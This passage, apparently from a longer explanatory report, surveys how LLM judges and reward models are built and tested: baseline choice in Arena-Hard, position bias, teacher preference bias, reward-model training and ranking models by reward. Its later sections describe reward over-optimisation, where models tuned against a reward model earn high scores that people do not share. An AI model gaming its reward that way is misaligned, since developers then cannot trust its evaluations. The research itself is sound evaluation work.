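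*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, March 2026) measured the effect of the choice of baseline on Arena-Hard v2.0's 750 prompts. Five open models each judged every pairing of 22 models, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. The paper used these to work out the ranking that each of the 22 would have produced as the baseline, and compared it with the same judge's ranking from all the pairs and with Arena's human ranking.

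Models in the middle of the ranking generally made the best baselines, and the strongest and weakest made the worst. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and Gemma 3 27B as the baseline, tau with the all-pairs ranking was 0.957, so about 5 of the 231 pairs were in the wrong order. When the baseline was OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, tau was 0.818 and about 21 pairs were in the wrong order. o3 was the worst baseline under all five judges, whichever ranking served as the standard.

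The reason, as in the worked example, is that a prompt helps rank two candidates only if their verdicts against the baseline differ. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. On those prompts, only the difference between a slight and a strong loss could separate the candidates. Averaged over all pairs, 45.5% of comparisons against o3 were informative in this sense, compared with 61.1% for o3-mini, the highest of the 22.

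Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750 prompts, which is too few to reliably detect a small difference between two candidates, even with o3-mini as the baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that if the better candidate is ahead on 55% of the prompts where the two verdicts differ, an evaluator needs 617 such prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That takes 1,012 prompts in total with o3-mini as the baseline and 1,372 with o3.

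The choice of baseline mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. Switching from the worst baseline to the best raised tau with Arena's human ranking by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. Switching from the worst judge to the best, with every pair compared, raised it by 0.18. The best judge reached a tau of only 0.51, so it put about three-quarters of the pairs in the same order as the voters. Li and colleagues reported 0.80 for the first version, but with different models and judges.

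AlpacaEval has the same weakness. A smaller test compared 11 models on its prompts. With a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline, the type that AlpacaEval 2 uses, the ranking had a tau of 0.78 with the all-pairs ranking. With either of two mid-ranking open models, Mixtral 8x22B or Qwen2 72B, as the baseline, tau was 0.96. Only Falcon 40B, a much weaker model, was a worse baseline than GPT-4 Turbo.

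### What the benchmarks can still distinguish in 2026

Strong models now score near the top of MT-Bench's scale. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran all three benchmarks on ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the average MT-Bench grade was 9.58 out of 10. Unlike in the original procedure, the judge saw each follow-up question without the first turn, and some other judges gave grades about two points lower. MT-Bench could still distinguish a weak student model from a decent one, but it is little help in deciding which of two good models is better.

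AlpacaEval 2 separates the weakest models from the rest but is a poor guide to the order of the others. Among the 23 models that Liu and colleagues tested, nine had length-controlled win rates between 44.9% and 49.2%, although their places on Arena ranged from 15th to 74th. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest win rate, 57.0%, but was 41st on Arena.

Arena-Hard v0.1 agreed with Arena for longer, but its baseline dates from March 2023. Scores on its first leaderboard, in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), ran from 3.0% to 82.6%, and only three models beat the baseline. A year later, 15 of the 23 models in Liu and colleagues' test beat it, and the top nine scored between 70% and 83%. Current models are stronger, so their scores should be bunched even more tightly.

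Version 2.0 is the most informative of the four for models of roughly o3-mini's strength. Its official baseline ranked first of the 22 on the measure of informative comparisons, and GPT-4.1 mini scores 48.6%, almost exactly the middle of the scale. Even on this version, Yorke found several neighbouring models within about two points of one another. Ayyagari found a similar problem on the older benchmarks, where four to six of every nine neighbouring ranked pairs were too close to separate under the main judge. The main cause was the limited number of prompts, so a more consistent judge would not solve the problem.

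A good baseline also goes out of date. Don-Yehiya and colleagues stress that it has to match the strength of the models under test, and o3-mini was in the middle of a group of models from 2025. It is probably too weak for the strongest models of late 2026, whose scores would cluster near the top. Li and colleagues promised frequent updates when they launched Arena-Hard, but LMArena's page for the dataset lists its last update as 1 May 2025.

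## How is a judge built?

MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard all turn an ordinary chat model into a judge by giving it a prompt. The judge's builder must also decide what it should work out before its verdict, how a program will read that verdict, and what to do if the verdict changes with the order of the answers. Some developers have trained smaller open models specifically to judge, often on evaluations written by GPT-4.

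### The instructions

Zheng and colleagues' prompt for comparing two MT-Bench answers starts with a paragraph of instructions. The judge must choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It must ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names. The user's question comes next, followed by the two answers, labeled "Assistant A" and "Assistant B".

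Under this prompt, the judge must reward detail but not length, and it has no guidance on how to weigh accuracy against creativity. A rubric is more explicit. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested one in which the judge scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5. The judge still names the winner separately, so its verdict may not match its scores.

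Criteria can also be specific to the request. For the letter to the landlord, they might include mentioning the damp and staying polite. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) combined task-specific criteria with averaging repeated scores. This raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test for judges and reward models, by up to 13.5 points, to 85.8%.

The designer also chooses how many answers the judge sees at once. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, call the options pointwise (scoring one answer, as in MT-Bench), pairwise (choosing between two, as in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard) and listwise (ranking several).

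### Reasoning and reference answers

Each token a model writes depends only on the tokens before it, so an explanation written after the verdict cannot affect the verdict. The MT-Bench prompt has the judge write a short explanation first. When Soumik had Claude Sonnet 4 analyse the answers step by step before giving a verdict, the model's agreement with people on 400 MT-Bench comparisons rose by 7.3 points.

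Reasoning does not help if the judge copies a mistake from one of the answers. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, a man buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. One model answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4, as the judge, listed the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared the second answer correct. When given only the question, it answered $280.

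Zheng and colleagues tried two remedies on ten mathematics questions, showing GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments. Telling it to solve the problem before comparing the answers reduced this to 6, but it often still repeated a mistake from the answers it was judging. The number fell to 3 when GPT-4 first solved the problem separately, without seeing the answers, and then received its own solution as a reference in the judge's prompt.

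However, a wrong reference answer can do harm. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, kept their judges from writing reference answers, partly for this reason and partly because solving a problem is usually harder than checking a solution.

Current reasoning models think before they reply, whether or not the prompt tells them to. How much this helps seems to depend on whether the judge already has the right answer. On *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), where the judge must work out which of two answers is correct, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at low reasoning effort and 80.9% at high effort. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that reducing the reasoning effort of ten newer models did not change their accuracy, but the prompts in that study included the verified answer.

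### Reading the verdict

A program has to find the verdict in the judge's reply. In MT-Bench, the judge ends its reply with A, B, or C for a tie. Newer judges often return JSON, a text format with named fields, and one field holds the verdict.

Strong models now rarely get the format wrong. Han and Kim found at most four unreadable replies among the 10,000 from each of their judges. Refusals were more common. Claude Opus 5.5 declined 76 requests and Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined 39. Small open models are less dependable, and some researchers let them try up to ten times. The benchmark's operator has to decide whether to retry a failed verdict, drop it or count it as a tie. Dropping refusals could bias the result, since they probably cluster on sensitive topics.

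### Swapping the order

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna about business etiquette in Japan, and called whichever came first the more detailed. It praised GPT-3.5's advice on dress and language when that answer came first, and Vicuna's advice on titles and eye contact when the order was reversed. Each explanation sounds reasonable, so someone who saw only one would have no reason to suspect that the order mattered.

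Judging both orders exposes the problem. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins both times:

| Choice with GPT-3.5's answer first | Choice with Vicuna's answer first | Combined verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 wins |
| Vicuna | Vicuna | Vicuna wins |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna | Tie (the judge chose the first answer twice) |
| Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | Tie (the judge chose the second answer twice) |

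The etiquette example belongs in the third row. A tie here can mean that the judge gave contradictory verdicts or that it rated the answers equally good, so a careful study reports the two cases separately.

Benchmarks differ in how they score a pair when the judge prefers one answer in one order and calls a tie in the other. Han and Kim count this as a tie, and JudgeBench counts it as a win for the preferred answer. Arena-Hard keeps both verdicts, so a slight win and a tie give the preferred answer 1.5 wins to 0.5. AlpacaEval judges each pair only once, in random order. Over many prompts, the random order gives neither model an advantage, but a single judgment can't show which verdicts depended on the order.

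### How much position bias remains

Zheng and colleagues tested early judges on pairs of similar GPT-3.5 answers, showing each pair in both orders. Claude-v1 gave consistent results in only 24% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and GPT-4 in 65%. GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first in another 30% of cases and whichever came second in 5%.

A judge that ignores position chooses each place exactly half the time when it sees every pair in both orders. GPT-4 chose the first place about 62.5% of the time, because the 30% of pairs where it chose the first place in both orders were partly canceled by the 5% where it chose the second place in both: $50 + (30 - 5)/2 = 62.5$. This overall lean doesn't measure how often a judge reverses itself, since even frequent reversals produce no lean if they are split evenly between the two places.

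Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured the position bias of 21 judges on MT-Bench answers in spring 2026. It ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B, and was 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always repeated their own verdicts when asked the same thing again, so repeating a judgment in the same order doesn't detect position bias.

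Several recent papers describe position bias as nearly solved. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found none in the five 2026 language-model judges it tested. Soumik found a bias of at most 0.04, on a scale where 1 means always choosing the first answer, but measured it with pairs of identical answers. This is a weak test because the 2023 judges also called identical answers a tie, yet had a strong position bias when the answers were merely similar.

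Answer order still affects verdicts on harder comparisons. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) gave four judges 1,200 pairs of summaries each and did not allow ties. Swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. The position a judge favours also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 pairs, and whichever came first for only one. Han and Kim's five judges gave the same result in both orders on 78.5% to 89.4% of Arena comparisons, so judging both orders is still worth the extra judge calls.

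### The 80% agreement of 2023

The MT-Bench paper made judges popular by reporting that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. That figure excludes ties, including those from contradictory verdicts. With ties included, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched the experts' only 66% of the time. On Arena votes, agreement was 87% without ties and 64% with them.

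Newer models have barely changed this result. The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested agreed with MT-Bench's human verdicts 79% to 85% of the time, excluding human ties, with a kappa between 0.38 and 0.51. There was little room for improvement because the experts agreed with each other only about that often. The old figure is therefore poor evidence for any particular judge today, but few researchers check the judge they use. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a finding that fewer than 8% of language-generation studies that used a model as a judge validated it against human judgments.

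### Training an open model to judge

A proprietary judge can be expensive, and outsiders can't inspect or control it. These are the main reasons for training open models as judges, according to Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*.

The early judges PandaLM, JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus 2 were built in the same basic way. Their developers collected requests with pairs of answers, had a proprietary model evaluate them, and tuned an open model on the evaluations. For JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus 2, the proprietary model was GPT-4. JudgeLM's dataset has more than 100,000 GPT-4 judgments, and its developers started from Vicuna, which had already been tuned on ChatGPT's answers. Prometheus 2's training prompts also include a rubric and a reference answer.

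The judge is trained with the usual instruction-tuning loss. The instruction is the request and its two answers, and the response is the teacher's explanation $v$ and verdict $y$. The verdict may be a single token after an explanation of several hundred tokens, so most of the loss comes from the wording of the explanation. Some developers therefore mix in examples whose response is only the verdict.

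More recent judges learn from their own reasoning. FARE, a family of judges from Xu and colleagues, starts with 2.5 million examples that have known verdicts. The verdicts come from people, from strong models, from checking answers against a key, or from inserting errors into correct answers. The model writes four evaluations of each example, so no teacher has to write the explanations. If any evaluations reach the right verdict, one of them is picked at random as training data, and the process repeats with the updated model.

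Reinforcement learning uses a similar signal more directly. It adjusts the judge to maximise its expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(v,y) \sim P_\theta}\left[R(v, y)\right]$$

In the simplest case, the reward $R$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that judges trained with checkable rewards learned to set out criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck whether each response was correct.

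*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on discussions between several stronger judges, keeping about 8,500 that reached the same verdict as an Arena voter. In one discussion, both of the answers being judged claim that if 5 shirts dry in 4 hours, 20 shirts will take 16, and a panellist points out that shirts dry at the same time. The small model then wrote every panellist's part itself, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct verdicts and useful discussion.

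### How trained judges score

JudgeBench tests whether a judge can recognise a correct answer. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right on only some attempts. They paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, which produced 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Both answers come from the same model, so their style does little to help a judge identify the correct one. The drawback is that models have particular difficulty judging pairs made from their own answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64% on GPT-4o's pairs but 45% on a set made from its own answers.

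The judge compares each pair of answers in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the correct answer both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25%, and always choosing the answer shown first would score zero.

| Judge | Training | JudgeBench score |
|---|---|---|
| PandaLM, 7B | Evaluations by a proprietary model | 13.1% |
| JudgeLM, 33B | Evaluations by GPT-4 | 35.7% |
| Auto-J, 13B | Evaluations by GPT-4 | 36.6% |
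| Prometheus 2, 8x7B | Evaluations by GPT-4 | 40.3% |
| J1, 70B | Reinforcement learning | 60.0% |
| FARE, 20B | Its own correct evaluations | 64.3% |
| JudgePanel, 14B | Panel discussions, then reinforcement learning | 68.0% |
| GPT-5 | No special training as a judge | 84.9% |

JudgePanel's result covers 620 pairs, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. Its headline score of 74.5% is higher because the judge does not have to be right in both orders. Adding that requirement lowers Llama 3.3 70B's score from 63% to 47%.

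The strongest result from a trained judge is 81.4%, by a model in *RLBFF* (2025) that rates each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect its verdict. General-purpose models have since moved further ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 96.4% of pairs in the test by Norman and colleagues, which judged each pair once. If it is equally accurate with the answers swapped, it must be right in both orders on at least 92.8% of pairs.

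Tan and colleagues also found that models judged answers about as accurately as they solved the same problems, which helps explain the early judges' low scores. GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly. Training a small model to copy GPT-4's evaluations does not give it GPT-4's ability to find the right answer. Trained judges are still useful when cost or access to the weights matters.

JudgeBench measures correctness, so it is a poor predictor of how well a judge matches human preferences. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on agreement with MT-Bench's human verdicts but among the last few on JudgeBench.

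### Inheriting the teacher's taste

A judge trained on GPT-4's evaluations can also learn GPT-4's preferences, including any preference GPT-4 has for its own answers. Liu and colleagues call this *teacher preference bias*, meaning that the judge chooses the teacher's answer much more often than that answer is better.

To measure it, they tuned one copy of Mistral 7B on GPT-4's evaluations of a set of answer pairs and another on GPT-3.5's evaluations of the same pairs. They then tested both copies on a filtered version of the OffsetBias dataset. In each test pair, another model had written the better answer, and GPT-4 had written the worse one, following instructions to make it misleading, incomplete or off-topic.

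The judge trained by GPT-4 chose the better answer only 18.2% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the judge trained by GPT-3.5. On ordinary MT-Bench and Arena comparisons, the GPT-4-trained judge was slightly more accurate, so a standard test would not have revealed the problem. But Mistral scored only 32.2% before any of this training, so the flawed answers already often misled it. The 8.7-point difference between the two trained judges is the better measure of GPT-4's influence.

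Some of that influence comes from the explanations. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment using only pairs on which both teachers gave the same verdict, and GPT-4's student was still 5 points worse. In its explanations, GPT-4 tended to praise informativeness, citations and depth, which are typical of its own answers. In one case, a judge trained on these explanations preferred a vivid, knowledgeable answer that was off-topic.

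Their remedy adds a cheaper assistant model that does not share the teacher's bias, either GPT-3.5 or Qwen2.5-7B. It has three stages:

1. The assistant judges the same pairs as GPT-4. A separate model learns from pairs on which the two agree, and its preferences are then used to filter the training data. For each pair, the researchers calculate how much this training raised the log-probability of GPT-4's chosen answer, minus the same figure for the rejected answer. They drop the pair if the difference is below 5.
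2. The assistant looks for serious flaws in both answers and rewrites GPT-4's explanation to take them into account.
3. The judge trains on the remaining verdicts and the rewritten explanations.

The table shows accuracy with GPT-4 as the teacher, with Qwen2.5-7B as the only teacher, and with each assistant.

| Training data | OffsetBias | MT-Bench | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 only | 18.2% | 70.0% | 58.3% |
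| Qwen2.5-7B only | 36.0% | 71.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as assistant | 39.1% | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4 with Qwen2.5-7B as assistant | 37.3% | 71.6% | 60.8% |

With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, the method more than doubled accuracy on OffsetBias. Filtering the verdicts alone raised it to 27.4%, and rewriting the explanations alone raised it to 33.5%. However, accuracy on RewardBench fell from 96.2% to 94.7%.

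Replacing GPT-4 with Qwen2.5-7B does almost as well on OffsetBias without the three stages. The main advantage of keeping GPT-4 is a better score on Arena comparisons. The method is also sensitive to the first-stage cut-off. With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, changing the cut-off from 5 to 0 lowers the OffsetBias score to 27.7%, and changing it to 10 lowers the score to 23.9%. Even the best version picks GPT-4's deliberately flawed answer in about six pairs out of ten.

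## How is a reward model built, and can it rank models?

A judge writes its verdict in words, which is slow and expensive for a developer who needs scores for hundreds of thousands of answers. A reward model instead reads a request and one answer and returns a single number. Developers use these numbers to filter training data, to pick the best of several answers, and to train language models by reinforcement learning. Some researchers also compare finished models by averaging the numbers over a set of prompts, although reward models are not trained to make that comparison.

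### From a language model to a single number

A reward model usually starts as an instruction-tuned language model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard design, in which the developer adds a small layer that converts the model's internal state at the last token into one number, the score for the whole answer.

The training data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, one *chosen* and one *rejected*. The Bradley–Terry formula that Arena uses for models applies here to answers, on a scale without the factor of 400. If the reward model gives the chosen answer a score of $r_c$ and the rejected one $r_r$, the probability that it assigns to the recorded preference is $\sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

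$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

Suppose an annotator prefers a polite letter to a landlord over a rude one, but the reward model gives the polite letter 0.7 and the rude one 1.2. The difference is −0.5, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the polite letter is 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. If training moves the scores to 1.5 and 0.5, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. At a difference of 3 the loss is 0.05, and widening the gap further reduces it very little. Training therefore has most effect on the pairs that the model still gets wrong.

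The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the added constant can differ for every prompt, and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

A reward model can also overgeneralize from good data. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that if many of the chosen answers are detailed or polite, the model may give more weight to detail and politeness even on requests where they are irrelevant.

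### Where the pairs come from

Human choices are expensive to collect, so language models now supply many of the labels. UltraFeedback (2023) was an early dataset labelled this way. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on two later collections. One, made for the Allen Institute's open Tulu 3 models, has 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o. The other, from Skywork AI, has 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. The Tulu data was better for teaching a reward model to spot factual errors, and the Skywork data was better for safety. Combining them gave the best average score for every starting model.

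Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, worked on a much larger scale. They gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs:

1. Annotators check a sample of pairs. They can use search engines and language models, but must make the final decision themselves.
2. A reward model trains on pairs labelled by language models, and the researchers test it on the pairs that people have checked.
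3. The researchers look for unchecked pairs that resemble the ones the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
4. Several language models label these new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples.

The second stage is automated. If the reward model's preference matches a pair's existing label, the pair passes this check. Otherwise, language models judge the pair. The label must also match the preference of a separate reward model trained only on human-checked pairs.

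The best of the main models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 85.8% on seven tests of reward models. The best earlier open model in the comparison had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8%. An 8B Qwen3 model trained on the same pairs averaged only 79.3%, so the data does not explain all of the gain.

Careful human work made the most difference. In a single-round test, filtering the pairs with language models alone raised the average by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In a separate comparison, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points, while those with search tools and written guidelines improved it by 3.2. Arena voters work in much the same conditions as the annotators without tools or guidelines.

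### Generative reward models

A *generative reward model*, such as J1, is a judge whose written verdicts serve as rewards. Its written reasons are easier to inspect than a score alone.

Like other judges, generative reward models have preferences that differ from people's. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied 12,249 human choices between answers to scientific questions. When one answer's lead in number of citations grew by one standard deviation, people became 3.5 points less likely to choose it, while Skywork-Critic-70B, a generative reward model, became 12.8 points less likely to.

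### How researchers test reward models

*RewardBench* (2024) gives a reward model pairs of answers and counts how often the better one gets the higher score. Random guessing would score 50%. Its "Chat Hard" category includes pairs designed to mislead the evaluator. One early reward model from OpenAssistant scored 83.2% on ordinary chat but 22.8% on Chat Hard. By 2025 the best open reward models scored about 95% overall. Liu and colleagues found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to over 90% did not reliably improve results on other tests.

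RewardBench 2 is harder. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in earlier tests. The six categories cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as ending every sentence with an emoji), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. For "Name a color of the rainbow", a good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring red to green.

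Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5%, although Gemini was much better at mathematics. Malik and colleagues also had chat models rate each answer separately from 1 to 10, and found that they often gave several answers the same rating. Reward models avoid most such ties because they score on a finer scale.

Neither benchmark directly measures agreement with ordinary users. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) to do this. Its human-preference part has 16,038 Arena votes on 20 models. A reward model scores both answers in each comparison, and its choices also produce a ranking of the 20 models. The table shows how often each reward model agrees with individual votes, excluding ties, and how closely its ranking matches the human ranking.

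| Evaluator | Agreement with votes | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as an Arena-Hard judge | 67.3% | 0.88 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.82 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.72 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.57 |
| A rule based only on length | 59.8% | 0.29 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.68 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.84 |

The last model agreed with fewer votes than any other evaluator in the study, but its ranking was closer to the human ranking than any other reward model's. Its errors must have largely cancelled out, while the length rule's errors consistently helped the same models.

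### Picking the best of several answers

In *best-of-N selection*, a language model writes $N$ answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, each choosing among 16 answers from an early version of Tulu 3. Reward models with higher RewardBench 2 scores tended to pick better answers, with a correlation of 0.87 between their average benchmark score and the average quality of the answers they picked.

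Generating more candidates raises the chance of getting a good answer, but also the chance of getting one that the reward model overrates. Suppose one answer in 50 is a neatly commented program that doesn't run, and the reward model always scores such programs highest. It would then pick a broken program 4% of the time with two candidates and 48% of the time with 32.

Selecting or training for a higher reward eventually makes the answers worse, which is called *over-optimisation*. Frick and colleagues saw it on a set of programming problems, where many reward models did worse as the number of candidate answers grew towards 32.

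### Training a model on the reward

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual goal is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new model $\pi$ has moved and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

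Data is *on-policy* when the model being trained wrote it and *off-policy* when another model did. Malik and colleagues also call a reward model on-policy if its starting model shares a lineage with the model it will be used to train. They also found that it helps to train the reward model on the same kind of prompts that PPO will use.

They trained the same early version of Tulu 3 with each of 17 reward models. Before PPO, it averaged 54.1 on nine tests of ability. The table shows nine of the reward models, with each one's result on best-of-16 selection, which used a different set of tests.

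| Reward model's starting model | Its training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu | Tulu, with labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Llama | Tulu and Skywork | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
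| Llama | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

Nine of the 17 reward models were strong on-policy models. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but PPO training with them produced results between 59.5 and 60.7. The benchmark could identify a very bad reward model, but among the decent ones, higher scores were not followed by visibly better results after PPO.

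The Llama-based reward model with the highest benchmark score in the table barely improved Tulu in training, although it was the best at choosing among 16 of Tulu's answers. The problem appeared only when training began to change the answers. This may be because PPO led Tulu towards kinds of answer that a reward model from another family scores less accurately. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of downloading that reward model.

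Frick and colleagues tested how the choice of reward model affects human preferences for the tuned model. They used nine reward models to choose among 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then tuned a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each one's choices. The tuning method was *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which learns from chosen and rejected answers without running the reward model during training. Arena users then cast 12,190 votes on the results. The untuned Llama scored 1178. The copy tuned on Athene-RM-70B's choices reached 1216, but four of the nine copies scored slightly below the untuned model.

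One of those four was trained with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the reward model that ranked Arena's models so well. Across the nine reward models, tau with the human ranking was almost unrelated to how well the resulting models did, while agreement with individual votes was the best predictor. A reward model can rank models if its errors cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a model trained on its choices also learns from the wrong ones.

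### When more reward means worse answers

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tracked over-optimisation during training. A 4-billion-parameter model was trained on rewards from a specially trained reward model of the same size. Its score on the study's separate "Gold" rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. When an off-the-shelf model supplied the rewards instead, the score peaked lower but was 542 at that step.

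Over-optimisation doesn't always happen so quickly. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) adjusted a reward so that its scores matched the probability that an answer was correct. The paper checked 25,600 answers from a training run against an answer key that the reward model had not seen. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, so the model had not found a way to earn undeserved reward. This is good evidence for short training runs on questions with a checkable answer, but weaker evidence for long runs or for open-ended tasks such as writing a letter to a landlord.

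### Ranking chat models by average reward

Ranking finished models by average reward requires no baseline model or voters, and anyone can repeat it with an open reward model. But an average of 3.1 means nothing by itself, because different reward models use different ranges. Malik and colleagues therefore converted scores to ranks before comparing them.

Scores for different prompts are not directly comparable either. If every candidate answers the same prompts, whatever constant the reward model adds for each prompt cancels out of the difference between two averages. If one candidate's refusals or failed answers drop out, it doesn't. And even on identical prompts, the average can disagree with the win rate:

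| Prompt | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to a landlord | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Capital of Tanzania | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Summary of a report | −2.0 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| Computer program | −1.0 | 3.0 | −4.0 |
| **Average** | **0.375** | **1.0** | **−0.625** |

Model A wins three prompts out of four, but model B has the higher average because of one large lead. The loss function trained the reward model to predict which answer people prefer, so a lead of 4 mostly reflects a high predicted probability that people prefer B's answer. B might still deserve to win if A's program is useless. Converting each lead into a probability and averaging the probabilities gives A a win rate of 47%, so the models are nearly equal by this third method.

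A single scale also hides differences between users. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of answers that are both good in general, but only one suits the person asking. Without information about that person, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model picked the suitable answer 67% to 72% of the time, depending on the topic. Averaging over more prompts will not show which model would suit a particular user.

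Despite these problems, average reward often ranks models in roughly the right order. In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) used five reward models to score answers from many language models to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. For all five, average reward had a strong positive correlation with Arena score, though the language models varied widely in strength, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

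The exceptions are more worrying because they were mostly of one kind. Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO is a small open model tuned on preference data. Its Arena score implies it should beat GPT-4o mini 42% of the time. By Zhu and colleagues' measure of the mismatch, that figure was about 79% with a Skywork reward model and between 71% and 74% with three of the other four. When the researchers scored all 228 models that had answers on AlpacaEval, preference-tuned models of around 7 billion parameters took many of the top places, ahead of much larger commercial models.

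Generative reward models made the same mistake to varying degrees. Arena scores imply that DeepSeek-V3 should beat the SimPO model about 71% of the time. Across 1,000 prompts, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B chose DeepSeek-V3 only 34% of the time, while the reasoning models Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1 chose it 76% and 78% of the time. The bias is therefore avoidable, but a reader can't tell from an average reward whether it is present.

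Zhu and colleagues suggest that the overrated models share training methods or datasets. A model tuned to score well on a particular reward model can get a high average from it even if people don't like the answers. In the training run whose Gold rating fell from 803 to 501, a ranking by training reward could easily have placed the later, worse version first.

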